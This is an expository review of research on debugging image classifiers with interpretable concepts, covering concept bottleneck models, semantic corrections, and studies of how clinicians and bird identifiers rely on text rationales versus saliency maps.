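A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that must base its decision on a set of features that people can interpret, which researchers in this field call concepts. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, describe it as two functions applied in turn:

$$\hat{y} = h(\phi(x)), \qquad \phi(x) \in \mathbb{R}^m$$

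The first function, *φ*, gives the photograph *x* a score for each of *m* concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach". The second, *h*, turns these scores into a class. It is usually a weighted sum in which most weights are zero, so a person can see which concepts count towards "waterbird".

Experts can correct such a model one prediction at a time. If the model has missed a lesion, a radiologist can change the score for "lesion", and the diagnosis may switch from benign to malignant. But the model will make the same mistake on the next patient. Enouen and Galhotra instead ask the expert to remove unwanted concepts from the whole model, and then retrain it.

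Retraining is necessary for two reasons. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, as "sand" would if the expert removed only "beach". A model that relied heavily on the beach may also have learned little about the birds, so it will perform badly once that concept is removed. But retraining on the same photographs can bring the problem back, because beaches still tend to appear with waterbirds in the training set.

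Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, breaks that link by changing how much each photograph counts. Suppose a training set has 50 waterbirds, 45 of them on a beach, and 50 landbirds, five of them on a beach. CBDebug first uses the model's concept scores to estimate which photographs contain a beach, so the expert does not have to label them. It then copies the data and shuffles the class labels in the copy, which leaves about 25 photographs in each combination of bird and background.

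Next, the software trains a small classifier to estimate *η*, the probability that a given combination comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of a photograph is

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The original data has 45 photographs of waterbirds on a beach and the copy has 25, so *η* = 25/70 and *u* ≈ 0.56. For waterbirds elsewhere, the counts are 5 and 25, so *η* = 25/30 and *u* = 5. The 45 beach photographs now count as much as 25 would, and so do the 5 taken elsewhere. The beach no longer helps to predict the class, so the model has to learn something about the birds.

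CBDebug also alters some of the photographs with low weights. It might paste a patch of bamboo onto a photograph of a waterbird on water and leave the label unchanged. If the concepts are words, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of an unwanted concept.

The weighting depends on having at least a few photographs that break the pattern. The Delft training set had none that broke the link between the gila woodpecker and the cactus, so no choice of weights could separate the two. An ornithologist could quickly strike out "cactus", but the practitioner would still have to find photographs of gila woodpeckers without a cactus.

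### The debugging sessions

Six computer-science graduate students acted as the experts for CBDebug. They reviewed models for two tasks. One task was telling waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the spurious feature. The other was telling cats from dogs, with an indoor or outdoor setting as the spurious feature. For each task, the students reviewed one PIP-Net model and one Post-hoc CBM model. Each concept in PIP-Net is a group of similar image patches, and the students saw the ten patches that activated it most. The concepts in Post-hoc CBM are words and phrases.

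Enouen and Galhotra measured worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. A model that relies on the background scores badly on this measure even if its average accuracy is high.

| Model and task | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | Removed, CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
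| Image patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

With CBDebug, the students' choices improved all four models. Removal alone helped the patch models slightly but seriously harmed the word models. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this is because the word models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for the patch models, and so had fewer left after removal. After ordinary retraining, the word model for birds replaced the removed background concepts with new ones, including "water" and "bamboo". After CBDebug, its most important concepts were all parts or colours of birds.

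The size of these gains is uncertain. The word model's result on birds had a standard deviation of 16 points, and CBDebug's weighting did slightly better on that test without the altered photographs, at 55.6%. The table also cannot show whether words or patches are the better form for feedback, because the two model types started at very different accuracies and learned different concepts.

The students only had to keep or remove each concept, which makes the method quick to use but limits what an expert can express. Removing a concept removes it for every class, so an expert cannot keep "water" for one species and reject it for another. Nor can an expert use the method to give the ornithologist's answer about "red body", which calls for new photographs. Experts do keep control over borderline cases. They can retain a background feature they expect to be reliable in practice, or remove a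 sound feature to find out what the model would use instead.

### Corrections that a region cannot express

Marking a region does not help when the model already looks in the right place. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits, each of which has its own colour in the training images. A network learned the training set perfectly but recognised only 23% of digits once the colours had changed. When it mistook a zero for a nine, its saliency map already highlighted the zero, so marking the digit as the correct region would not have fixed the mistake.

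The Delft model's reliance on green to recognise monk parakeets poses the same difficulty. An ornithologist could draw a perfect outline of the parakeet, and the model could stay within it while still using only the colour. The ornithologist needs the correction Stammer and colleagues give as an example, "never focus on the color to make your decision".

To make such corrections possible, Stammer and colleagues built a model in two parts. The first turns an image into a table that lists each object with its size, shape, colour and material. The second classifies the image from the table. A user can therefore correct the model's explanation in two places, and the training loss has a term for each:

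$$L_{\text{expl}} = \lambda \sum_i r(A_i^{v}, \hat{e}_i^{v}) + (1-\lambda) \sum_i r(A_i^{s}, \hat{e}_i^{s})$$

For image *i*, *A<sub>i</sub><sup>v</sup>* is a mask over the pixels and *A<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup>* is a mask over the table's entries. The two *ê* terms are the model's explanations in the same two forms, and *r* measures how far an explanation departs from the user's correction. A region correction marks pixels, while a semantic correction can mark "colour" as irrelevant for one image, one class or the whole dataset.

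The researchers tested both kinds of correction on computer-generated scenes of simple solids. One class consisted of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was always grey in the training images but could be any colour in the test images. They gave region corrections to an ordinary network and semantic corrections to the table-based model.

| Dataset and correction | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
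|---|---|---|
| Three classes, regions | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| Three classes, semantic | 81.7% | 91.3% |
| Seven classes, regions | 84.5% | 89.3% |
| Seven classes, semantic | 91.0% | 95.0% |

On the three-class dataset, region corrections taught the network to focus on the relevant objects but barely improved its accuracy, while semantic corrections raised accuracy by almost ten points. This is the clearest evidence that some bugs require a correction about a property rather than a location. But region corrections can help even in scenes designed to make them fail. On the seven-class dataset, they produced a slightly larger gain than semantic corrections, though the table-based model had less room to improve.

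These experiments show what a correction could achieve under ideal conditions. Stammer and colleagues simulated a user who always gave the right answer, and the semantic corrections included the full rule for each class. The first part of the table-based model had also learned from labelled objects, so it recognised their attributes almost perfectly. A practitioner with photographs of real birds has no such table and would have to build one, which can introduce naming errors.

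A general rule applies to all images at once, so it can also have side effects and spread a mistake. When Stammer and colleagues gave the table-based model a rule never to use grey, accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%. But overall accuracy, which gives the three classes equal weight, rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so average accuracy on the other two classes must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied a good deal between runs, so the exact size of this loss is uncertain.

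### Absences and relations

Finzel (2024), in *Human-Centered Explanations*, points out that words can also express absences and relations between parts, which heatmaps show poorly or not at all. In colon cancer, for example, the stage of a tumour depends on which layers of tissue it has invaded. A heatmap can highlight the tumour and the fat beside it, but cannot show that the diagnosis depends on the two touching.

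A written rule can state this relation, and pathologists can edit it. Finzel describes LearnWithME, a system that presents its explanations as such rules. An expert can correct a wrong label or change the explanation, and the software turns the change into a constraint that the next version of the model must satisfy.

After the three-year project behind this system, Finzel was more cautious about corrections than the practitioners in Delft. Corrections improved the models in some cases, but probably not in many. They worked best when one constraint could filter out a whole type of noise, which saved the experts from correcting images individually. They could do harm when the expert was biased or unsure, or when a constraint removed something the model needed to recognise another class. Even when constraints did not improve a model, they were useful for exploring how it behaved.

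### Whether the words themselves make the difference

Some of the advantages attributed to words may come from giving the expert a list of separate features. The students who reviewed PIP-Net could strike out a group of bamboo patches for the whole dataset as easily as the word "bamboo". A practitioner could also email a page of patches. Words add the ability to name a property, a condition, a relation or an absence, and to compare a feature with a written description of the species.

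Results from the CBDebug sessions tentatively suggest that pictures are easier to judge consistently than words, the opposite of what the practitioners in Delft would have expected. Two students reviewed each trained model. On the patch models, they agreed 97.9% of the time for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs, compared with 51.4% and 44.8% on the word models.

The students judged different concepts as words and as patches, so the result does not show that patches are generally better. Enouen and Galhotra had deliberately added possible spurious concepts to the word lists. The patch models also had many more concepts, and two people who keep most of a long list will agree on most of it. But the result undermines the assumption that a word has one obvious interpretation. For example, a student might read "tree-clinging-like body" as a description of a bird's shape or of its habitat.

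A fair test would give ornithologists the same learned features as words, as image patches and as both, including some planted bugs. It would record how many features they judged correctly, how long they took and how often they agreed. It would also have to measure ease separately from accuracy, since experts can accept a fluent explanation of a wrong prediction.

The CBDebug sessions are no substitute for that test, because they required almost no expertise. Enouen and Galhotra also tried replacing the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, which judged the word concepts without seeing any images. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was 58.3% for birds and 87.5% for cats and dogs, close to the results with the students. This confirms that a practitioner can pass a list of words to a person or a model with no access to the tool, but it also shows how easy the judgements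 were. The model's instructions defined any feature that was not a physical part of the object as spurious. That rule is enough to reject "beach", but it would not help anyone decide whether "red body" describes every pine grosbeak.

Domain experts may need words less than practitioners think. Finzel argues that experts usually look for structures that match what they already know, and that highlighting may be enough to help them find these. Novices need more of the detail spelled out because they do not yet know which structures matter. In one of the projects Finzel reviews, pathologists judged a tissue classifier by looking at heatmaps from different layers of the network. They found the intermediate layers particularly important for capturing the structures that a correct classification depends on. The pathologists gave useful feedback on the model from pictures, but nobody compared their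 judgements with what they would have said about a list of words.

This may explain why practitioners asked for text. The participants in Delft needed phrases such as "red crown" because they did not know birds, whereas an ornithologist would recognise the highlighted patch at once. Words may be more useful to the practitioner, who has to understand the ornithologist's answer and use it to change the data.

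Experts may also disagree, whether they are judging words or image regions. One ornithologist might reject all habitat features, while another might keep "water" for a duck because users will mostly photograph ducks on ponds. They disagree about how people will use the model, but a practitioner who asks only for a yes or no won't learn that. A short free-text comment from each expert may therefore be more useful than a third expert's vote.

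Some of what experts know is hard to put into words. Birdwatchers often recognise a species by its "giss", a general impression of its size and shape, before they notice any particular mark. If a model learned a similar feature, a written list might describe it as "slender body", and an ornithologist might reject the phrase as too vague to separate two species. The same ornithologist might immediately see that the model had picked up a real difference if shown the photographs that activate the feature most strongly.

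## How text and saliency maps change experts' agreement with a model

Experts also use models in their own work, for instance when a program suggests a diagnosis and explains it. The explanation can affect whether they accept the diagnosis. In an experiment with chest X-rays, clinicians preferred free-text rationales to saliency maps, but they accepted more of the model's mistakes when a rationale was the only explanation they had.

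### The chest X-ray experiment

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to question a model but would still use its help.

Each participant examined 80 X-rays. Each X-ray came with some information about the patient and a finding suggested by the AI, such as "pneumonia". The AI gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a saliency map for 20, a free-text rationale for 20, and both for 20. Participants judged the finding to be not present, maybe present or definitely present, and rated how useful each explanation was. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

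Participants believed they were working with four different AI models, but the same classifier made every prediction and only the explanations differed. Grad-CAM produced the saliency maps. A language model wrote the rationales from the classifier's image features and predicted finding, much as in Hendricks and colleagues' bird system. The language model was trained on sentences from radiology reports that link a finding to the evidence for it. A wrong prediction therefore came with reasons for the wrong finding, written in the style of a radiologist.

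Three expert radiologists decided whether each suggested finding was present. They also rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. When the AI's finding was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed out signs that would be relevant to it, so an explanation for a wrong finding could still score well. Kayser and colleagues distinguish this rating from faithfulness, which the experiment did not measure.

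The radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present, even after the researchers dropped the most disputed X-rays. Some of the participants' answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous images.

### What the clinicians preferred

At the end, participants ranked the four versions of the AI.

| Version | Mean rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
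| Free-text rationale | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Rationale and saliency map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Slightly more participants ranked the combination first than the rationale alone, but almost nobody ranked the rationale last. Participants also judged the model with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate, on average, than the model with rationales, although the two were equally accurate. The radiologists had generally rated the maps as more correct than the rationales, so the quality of the explanations does not account for this difference.

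### How often they were right

To compare the versions fairly, Kayser and colleagues had to allow for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between X-rays. They estimated the probability *p<sub>ij</sub>* that participant *i* would judge image *j* correctly:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a + \beta_{2,t} + \beta_{3,t}\,a + \beta_{4,t}\,q + \beta_{5,t}\,a\,q + u_i + v_j$$

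Here *a* is 1 if the AI's advice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the radiologists' rating of the explanation, relative to the average for its type. The subscript *t* marks coefficients that differ by type of explanation. *u<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* represent the participant's skill and the image's difficulty. The equation includes the product *aq* because a good explanation can help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong. The accuracy figures below are estimates from this equation, not raw counts.

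Across all the X-rays, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who had only a rationale scored 7.3 percentage points lower than those who had both explanations, and 6.2 points lower than those who had only a map. They also agreed with the AI more often overall, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions.

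The overall figures don't show the harm of agreeing with the AI when it is wrong, because extra agreement helps when it is right. A loss of 7 points on the 30% of X-rays that the AI got wrong lowers overall accuracy by about 2 points, and a gain of 3 points on the other 70% is enough to cancel that. With a less accurate AI, the same tendency to agree would lower overall accuracy.

Over-reliance was worst when the AI was wrong but the rationale contained a lot of correct information. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to accept the mistake than if they had seen no explanation.

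### Good explanations of wrong answers

Kayser and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups by whether the advice was right and whether the explanation's rating fell in the upper or lower half.

| Case | AI's advice | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Poor | The AI suggested atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung), and the poor explanations helped clinicians spot the mistake |
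| Confusing | Right | Poor | The AI correctly found aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs), but clinicians did worse than with no explanation |
| Misleading | Wrong | Good | The AI suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), and the explanations led clinicians to agree |
| Convincing | Right | Good | The AI correctly found pneumonia, and clinicians were highly accurate, especially with a rationale |

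In revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matches the quality of the advice, accuracy was highest with both a map and a rationale. It was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 4.5 higher than with the map alone and 7.1 higher than with the rationale alone. Estimated accuracy was 76.5% with a rationale alone, and so about 84% with both. Elsewhere the paper reports what appears to be the same gain over no explanation as 4.3 points, so its exact size is unclear. Unlike some of the other effects, this gain remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

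In confusing and misleading cases, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Combining saliency maps with text lowered it by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance.

A clinic cannot get the 6.3-point gain simply by showing both explanations, because nobody knows in advance whether the quality of an explanation will match the quality of the advice. Across all cases, the combination had no significant advantage. To get that gain, developers would have to build a system whose explanations get visibly worse when its answers are wrong.

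Rationales did have an advantage when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In these cases, participants with a rationale scored 6.6 points above those with a map and 5.7 above those with both, probably because of the same readiness to agree. The content of a rationale affected participants' accuracy less than the content of a map did, so a poor rationale was less likely to make them reject the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

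### Why a bad map is easier to reject than a bad sentence

When participants correctly rejected the AI's finding, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. This suggests that incoherent maps helped them notice that something was wrong. Kayser and colleagues found no such pattern for rationales, with or without a map.

If the AI suggests pneumonia but its saliency map highlights the patient's shoulder, anyone who reads X-rays can see that the explanation makes no sense. A written rationale that mentions a faint shadow at the base of the left lung sounds sensible whether or not the shadow exists, so the reader has to check the image for it.

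Participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with a rationale and 43.1 with both. Poor explanations did not slow them down, so they do not seem to have examined the X-rays much more closely when they needed to. Adding a map to a rationale is a precaution that took almost no extra time.

Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may trust rationales because the language sounds assertive or human, but they did not test this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes another possibility, that people take an explanation as a general sign that the AI is competent and follow its advice without checking. Any explanation could have this effect, so it would explain the difference between text and maps only if people find text more impressive. The clinicians' low estimate of the accuracy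 of the model with maps suggests that they did.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that experiments have generally failed to show that explanations prevent over-reliance. Researchers had hoped they would, since someone who sees flawed reasoning should be less likely to accept the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) adds that explanations can make people more confident, and make an AI seem more useful, without improving decisions. The X-ray results give some support to the idea that explanations prevent over-reliance, but mainly for explanations that include an image.

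### Incorrect explanations in bird identification

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied the same problem with 136 people and used a bird quiz to classify 83 as experts and 53 as non-experts. Participants named the bird in a photograph, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. About half got free-text rationales from a version of Hendricks and colleagues' system. The others got the three training photographs that the system treated as most similar. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 birds each participant saw. Half of the explanations for its right answers were incorrect, as were half of those for its wrong answers.

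Because participants answered twice, the researchers could tell when the AI had changed someone's mind, which the X-ray experiment could not do for an individual answer. They used two measures:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer}}{\text{all wrong first answers where the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer}}{\text{all right first answers where the AI was wrong}}$$

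If someone initially identifies four birds correctly that the AI gets wrong, then switches to the AI's answer on one of them, their relative self-reliance is 3/4 and their over-reliance is 1/4.

When the AI was right, a correct explanation made non-experts more likely to switch to its answer, and the effect was weaker among experts. This held for both kinds of explanation, though it was only borderline significant for rationales. When the AI was wrong, experts were better than non-experts at keeping their own correct answer. Whether the rationale was correct made no significant difference to this. As with the X-rays, an incorrect rationale did not reliably alert people to the AI's error, though a null result is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

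The study counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one. *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a shorter account of the study by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, gives the example of a bird that the AI wrongly called an American goldfinch. The explanation described a small yellow bird with black and white wings. That description matches a goldfinch in a field guide, so a reader could catch the mistake only by looking carefully at the photograph.

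The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, some of which said that the bird was "definitely" a certain species and others that it "might be". Tone had no significant effect on either measure. This is some evidence against the idea that people over-rely on text because it sounds assertive, although a single adverb is a weak test.

Morrison and colleagues deliberately drew no conclusion about whether text or pictures worked better. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) later described what appears to be the same experiment and reported that the effect of each medium depended on people's cognitive style (whether they take in words or images more easily). So the best medium may vary within a profession as well as between professions. Spitzer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Robbemond and colleagues, in which people performed better with mixtures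 of text, audio and graphics than with any one alone. The X-ray study also found a benefit from combining explanations, at least when the explanation matched the advice.

### When text helps people understand a model

Text did better in an experiment with a different task. Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, asked 280 members of the public to predict which emotion a model would assign to photographs of faces. Participants first studied examples of the model's right and wrong answers. They then saw 28 new faces without the model's answers, and for each one named the emotion they saw themselves and the one they expected the model to choose. The model was right about half of the faces.

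One group had no explanations. Three groups had general-purpose visual explanations, including saliency maps. The other three had explanations based on facial action units, a standard list of muscle movements such as wrinkling the nose. These explanations were a list of semantic features ("Inner Brow Raised, Lips Parted"), outlines around the matching parts of the face, or both. The list and the outlines referred to the same movements, so switching between them comes close to changing only the medium.

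People shown the list, alone or with the outlines, predicted the model's answers better than people shown no explanation. The combination also beat the outlines alone, but the researchers report no significant difference between it and the list alone. None of the purely visual explanations produced a significant improvement. Nahulanthran and colleagues point out that only the words describe an action. An outline around an eyebrow does not show that the eyebrow has gone up, just as a saliency map on a parakeet's wing does not show that the model used the wing's colour.

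The researchers also measured appropriate trust, which meant that participants expected the model to agree with their own reading of a face when the model was right and to disagree when it was wrong. The list, the outlines and the combination all improved this measure, with no significant difference between them. Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction showed no significant differences at all, so people performed better with some explanations but did not rate them more highly.

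These results are compatible with the over-reliance in the X-ray study because the tasks differ. The clinicians saw the model's answer and could accept it, while the people looking at faces had to work the answer out. Text may help people predict a model's answers and also make them too willing to follow them.

The list may also have taught them little about the model's reasoning. A second network produced it from the emotion classifier's features and predicted emotion, so the list could contain hints of the answer. Someone who reads "Nose Wrinkled" may guess "disgust" correctly without learning what the classifier responded to in the image.

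### Why clinicians and practitioners chose differently

Almost all the practitioners in Delft preferred visual explanations, while the clinicians ranked text first and saliency maps last. No study has given both groups the same explanations and task, so the reasons below are inferences from how the two experiments differed.

The clinicians knew their subject, unlike the practitioners, who did not know birds. A clinician who read a phrase such as "fluid at the base of the lung" would picture it and could then look for it in the X-ray.

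The two groups also read different kinds of text. The rationales in the X-ray study were sentences modelled on radiology reports, which clinicians read routinely. The text in the Delft tool consisted only of lists of semantic features. Each group may have chosen the format it was used to, since people who build image models are familiar with saliency maps.

The most important difference is probably the task. A clinician was deciding whether to accept one suggested finding on one X-ray, and a sentence linking the finding to its evidence suits that decision well. The practitioners were looking for patterns across many predictions and found pictures easier to scan.

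The images also differ. A cactus is easy to see when a saliency map highlights it, but a blurred patch over part of a lung can cover several faint shadows, and the clinician has to work out which one the model responded to. The written rationale at least names one. Anyone would dislike poor maps, so the clinicians' ranking may reflect how Grad-CAM performs on chest X-rays more than the value of visual explanations in general.

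### What carries over to debugging

Practitioners debugging a model usually know the right answer because the test photographs are labeled. A rationale is therefore unlikely to make them accept a wrong answer, but it can still point them to the wrong cause of an error or hide an implicit failure, as the brown-body rationale for the gila woodpecker would.

High ratings from experts don't rule this out. A practitioner debugging the model needs a rationale that mentions the cactus, even though an ornithologist would probably give it a low rating and it might make a birdwatcher doubt a correct answer.

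The case for showing a saliency map beside a rationale does seem to carry over to debugging. If the rationale refers to the brown body and the map highlights the cactus, the two explanations conflict, and the practitioner has a reason to cover the cactus and run the model again. Agreement between them would prove little, since both can be wrong. The benefit of spotting conflicts is plausible but untested, because nobody in the X-ray study was looking for bugs.

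Over-reliance also matters when a practitioner asks a domain expert to check predictions on unlabelled images. An expert who first sees the model's answer and a fluent rationale may approve mistakes they would have caught alone. The practitioner can avoid this by recording the expert's own answer before revealing the model's, as the bird study did. The practitioner can then see whether the expert changed their answer and check whether the change was towards a right answer or a wrong one.

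This precaution may become more important as models write better explanations. The program in the X-ray study learned to write short explanations from radiology reports. A more capable vision-language model could write longer, more polished ones for both its right and wrong answers. More of its wrong answers would then fall into the misleading category, where the clinicians who had only text did worst.

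## Searching learned features and training images during debugging

A practitioner who suspects that a bird classifier relies on cacti can browse saliency maps for cacti or search for "cactus" directly. The search might cover the images, the features the model has learned, or the training images behind one prediction. All three searches return photographs, so they are easy to confuse, but they test different hypotheses.

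| Search for | Starts from | Returns | Can test whether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that contain something | A word, phrase or example image | Photographs with a cactus, with their labels and predictions | The model makes more mistakes on gila woodpeckers without a cactus |
| Features the model has learned | A word, phrase or example image | Parts of the model that respond to cacti, with the photographs that activate them most | The model can detect cacti |
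| Training images that influenced a prediction | One prediction | Training photographs that made the prediction more or less likely | A mislabelled photograph contributed to the prediction |

Finding a cactus in a photograph, or a part of the model that responds to cacti, shows that the feature is present, but not that the model uses it to classify the bird. To test whether it does, a practitioner has to change the cactus, or the model's response to it, and see whether the prediction changes.

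### The query page in the Delft tool

The Delft debugging tool had a search page where users typed in one or more features and chose how to combine them. They could also add a bird species and limit the search to correct or incorrect predictions. The page returned the scores of a feature, the matching photographs, or a table laid out like the confusion matrix. Each cell showed what share of its photographs had the feature and what share of all photographs with the feature fell in that cell.

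Balayn and colleagues designed the query page as a substitute for "what if" questions. In the earlier interviews, a few practitioners had wanted to alter images, for example by removing the cactus, to see how the predictions changed. A tool for this was too complex to build, so users instead compared photographs that had a feature with others that lacked it.

All 18 participants browsed the explanations on display, which was familiar and took less effort than searching. Only half ran queries, mostly to check a hypothesis they already had. Someone who thought a feature was causing one type of mistake could use the table to see whether the feature appeared only in photographs with that mistake. Some participants ran two queries that differed by one feature, to estimate how much that feature mattered.

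Four participants explored the data by searching for combinations of features, true species and predicted species. They checked what these combinations looked like and whether the photographs covered them well, then refined their ideas about what was wrong with the dataset.

Three participants said queries were especially efficient for someone who already knew which features to expect and which often cause trouble. One of them worked with X-rays, where models are known to pick up things in the background, such as part of a pacemaker, and wanted to query those directly. None of the participants had this kind of knowledge about birds, which may be one reason half of them never used the page.

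The tool's features covered only what the saliency maps highlighted in a sample of test photographs, so a query for "cactus" would probably miss a photograph in which the map did not highlight the cactus. The tool also could not show that every training photograph of a gila woodpecker included a cactus, which was the actual bug. Balayn and colleagues recommend that future tools let users explore both the model and the training data.

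### Why a gap in accuracy is not proof

Suppose that a practitioner searches 50 test photographs of gila woodpeckers for cacti and gets these results:

| | Photographs | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| No cactus | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points. Even with so few photographs, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 26 to 74 points. But the two groups may differ in other ways. Birds on cacti tend to be in the open, while birds in gardens may be half hidden by leaves. If 27 of the cactus photographs and 8 of the others show the whole bird, and the model labels exactly those 35 correctly, the table would be the same even though the model ignores the cactus.

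The practitioner could look for such differences by comparing only photographs that show the whole bird, but this tests one alternative explanation at a time, and only those the practitioner has thought of. Editing the photographs is a better test because the bird, the light and the camera angle stay the same. The practitioner takes the 27 correctly labelled photographs, replaces each cactus with a bare branch, and runs the model again. A branch is better than empty sky because a bird perched on nothing would look unlike anything in the training data.

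As a comparison, the practitioner makes an edit of similar size to the background of each photograph. If removing the cactus changes 18 of the 27 labels and the background edit changes only one, the model almost certainly relies on something about the cactus. If removing the cactus changes two labels and the background edit changes one, the gap in the table probably has another cause. The practitioner can also add a cactus to the 12 misclassified photographs without one. If this corrects many of the labels, it further confirms the bug.

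### What happens when people make the edits

The 24 participants in *Interactivity x Explainability* could edit images of birds and watch the explanation change. *How Do You Take Your Ice Cream?* (Panigrahi, 2025), a longer account of the study, reports six participants for each combination of high or low expertise in machine learning and in birds. They saw three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, lists of concepts with bars showing their importance, and prototypes, which match regions of the photograph to similar regions of training images. For each kind, they tried a static version and three interactive ones, then named the parts of the bird that mattered most and least to the prediction.

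One interactive version had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation, which twelve participants said made the explanations less overwhelming. Another version added overlays when the user hovered over the explanation. Hovering over a heatmap or prototype showed the name of the body part, and hovering over a concept in the list showed its location in the image. Eighteen participants liked these overlays, and participants rated them as the easiest way to connect pixels with words. Participants in Delft had made the same connection using semantic features such as "red crown".

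The third version offered six menus, each of which switched one attribute of the bird between two options, such as a red or a blue wing. The picture, the predicted species and the explanation could all change in response. Many people found this version overwhelming, and 11 participants struggled to separate the effects of the edits because the attributes interacted. Most coped by changing one attribute at a time and resetting it before trying the next, as happened in 61 of 72 trials. The study recommends that tools offer fewer options and prevent users from making several edits at once.

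Despite the difficulty, 20 participants found the edits useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Six used the edits to work out what the static concept lists meant. Those lists showed concepts absent from the photograph as crossed out, which had confused many people until they changed the bird and saw the bars respond.

These benefits are mostly self-reported, and the explanations were mock-ups, so the study cannot show whether editing helps people find real bugs. Sessions were also short, with about two minutes per explanation. The researchers warn that someone could keep editing until the explanation matched what they already believed. Practitioners can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which edits to make and what result would count against their hypothesis.

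### Searching a model's internal units by phrase

Dreyer and colleagues introduced SemanticLens, a method for searching a model's units through the images that activate them most strongly. A unit is usually a single neuron, but it can also be a feature of a sparse autoencoder. For each unit, the software crops these images to the region the unit responded to. For one unit of a woodpecker model, the crops might show cactus arms with parts of birds at the edges.

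The software then averages the crops' vectors from CLIP or a similar model to get a vector for the unit:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

Here *E<sub>k</sub>* is the set of crops for unit *k*, and *F*(*x*) is the vector for crop *x*. Averaging weakens whatever appears in only a few crops, such as parts of birds. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average changed little after about 30 images.

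When a practitioner types "cactus", the software turns the word into a vector too and looks for the unit with the highest value of

$$s(\vartheta_{\text{cactus}}, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\text{empty}}, \vartheta_k)$$

The function *s* is cosine similarity, and the vector *ϑ*<sub>empty</sub> comes from a text template with no concept filled in. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that a unit would have to any text. If one unit scores 0.30 for "cactus" and 0.24 for the empty template, its result is 0.06. A second unit that scores 0.28 and 0.16 gets 0.12, so it ranks higher even though its raw similarity to "cactus" is lower.

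Dreyer and colleagues tried phrase search on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. A search for "person" found a unit that responded to hijabs and another that responded to dark skin. A search for "watermark" found units that responded to text printed over images. Earlier researchers had discovered such units more or less by chance. Phrase search lets a practitioner check for a known problem in any model whose units are interpretable enough.

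The averaging step works poorly for a unit that responds to several unrelated things, because the averaged vector lies between them and may match no phrase well. Dreyer and colleagues also measure clarity, the average similarity between all pairs of a unit's crops. A practitioner should look at the crops before accepting a match, especially when clarity is low.

### From detecting a feature to using it

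A search can show that a unit responds to a concept such as cacti. SemanticLens also estimates how relevant the unit was to a prediction by tracing the predicted class's score back through the network. For example, the unit for dark skin was relevant when the model identified steel drums, which is a reason to suspect that the model uses people's skin colour in the pictures to recognise the instrument.

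Relevance scores, like saliency maps, are estimates, so Dreyer and colleagues also tested their ResNet50 on new images. When the model identified oxen, the relevant units included some for palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many of the training images showed farmers working with the animals. The researchers generated images of these things without an ox and compared the model's "ox" scores for them with its scores for real photographs of oxen.

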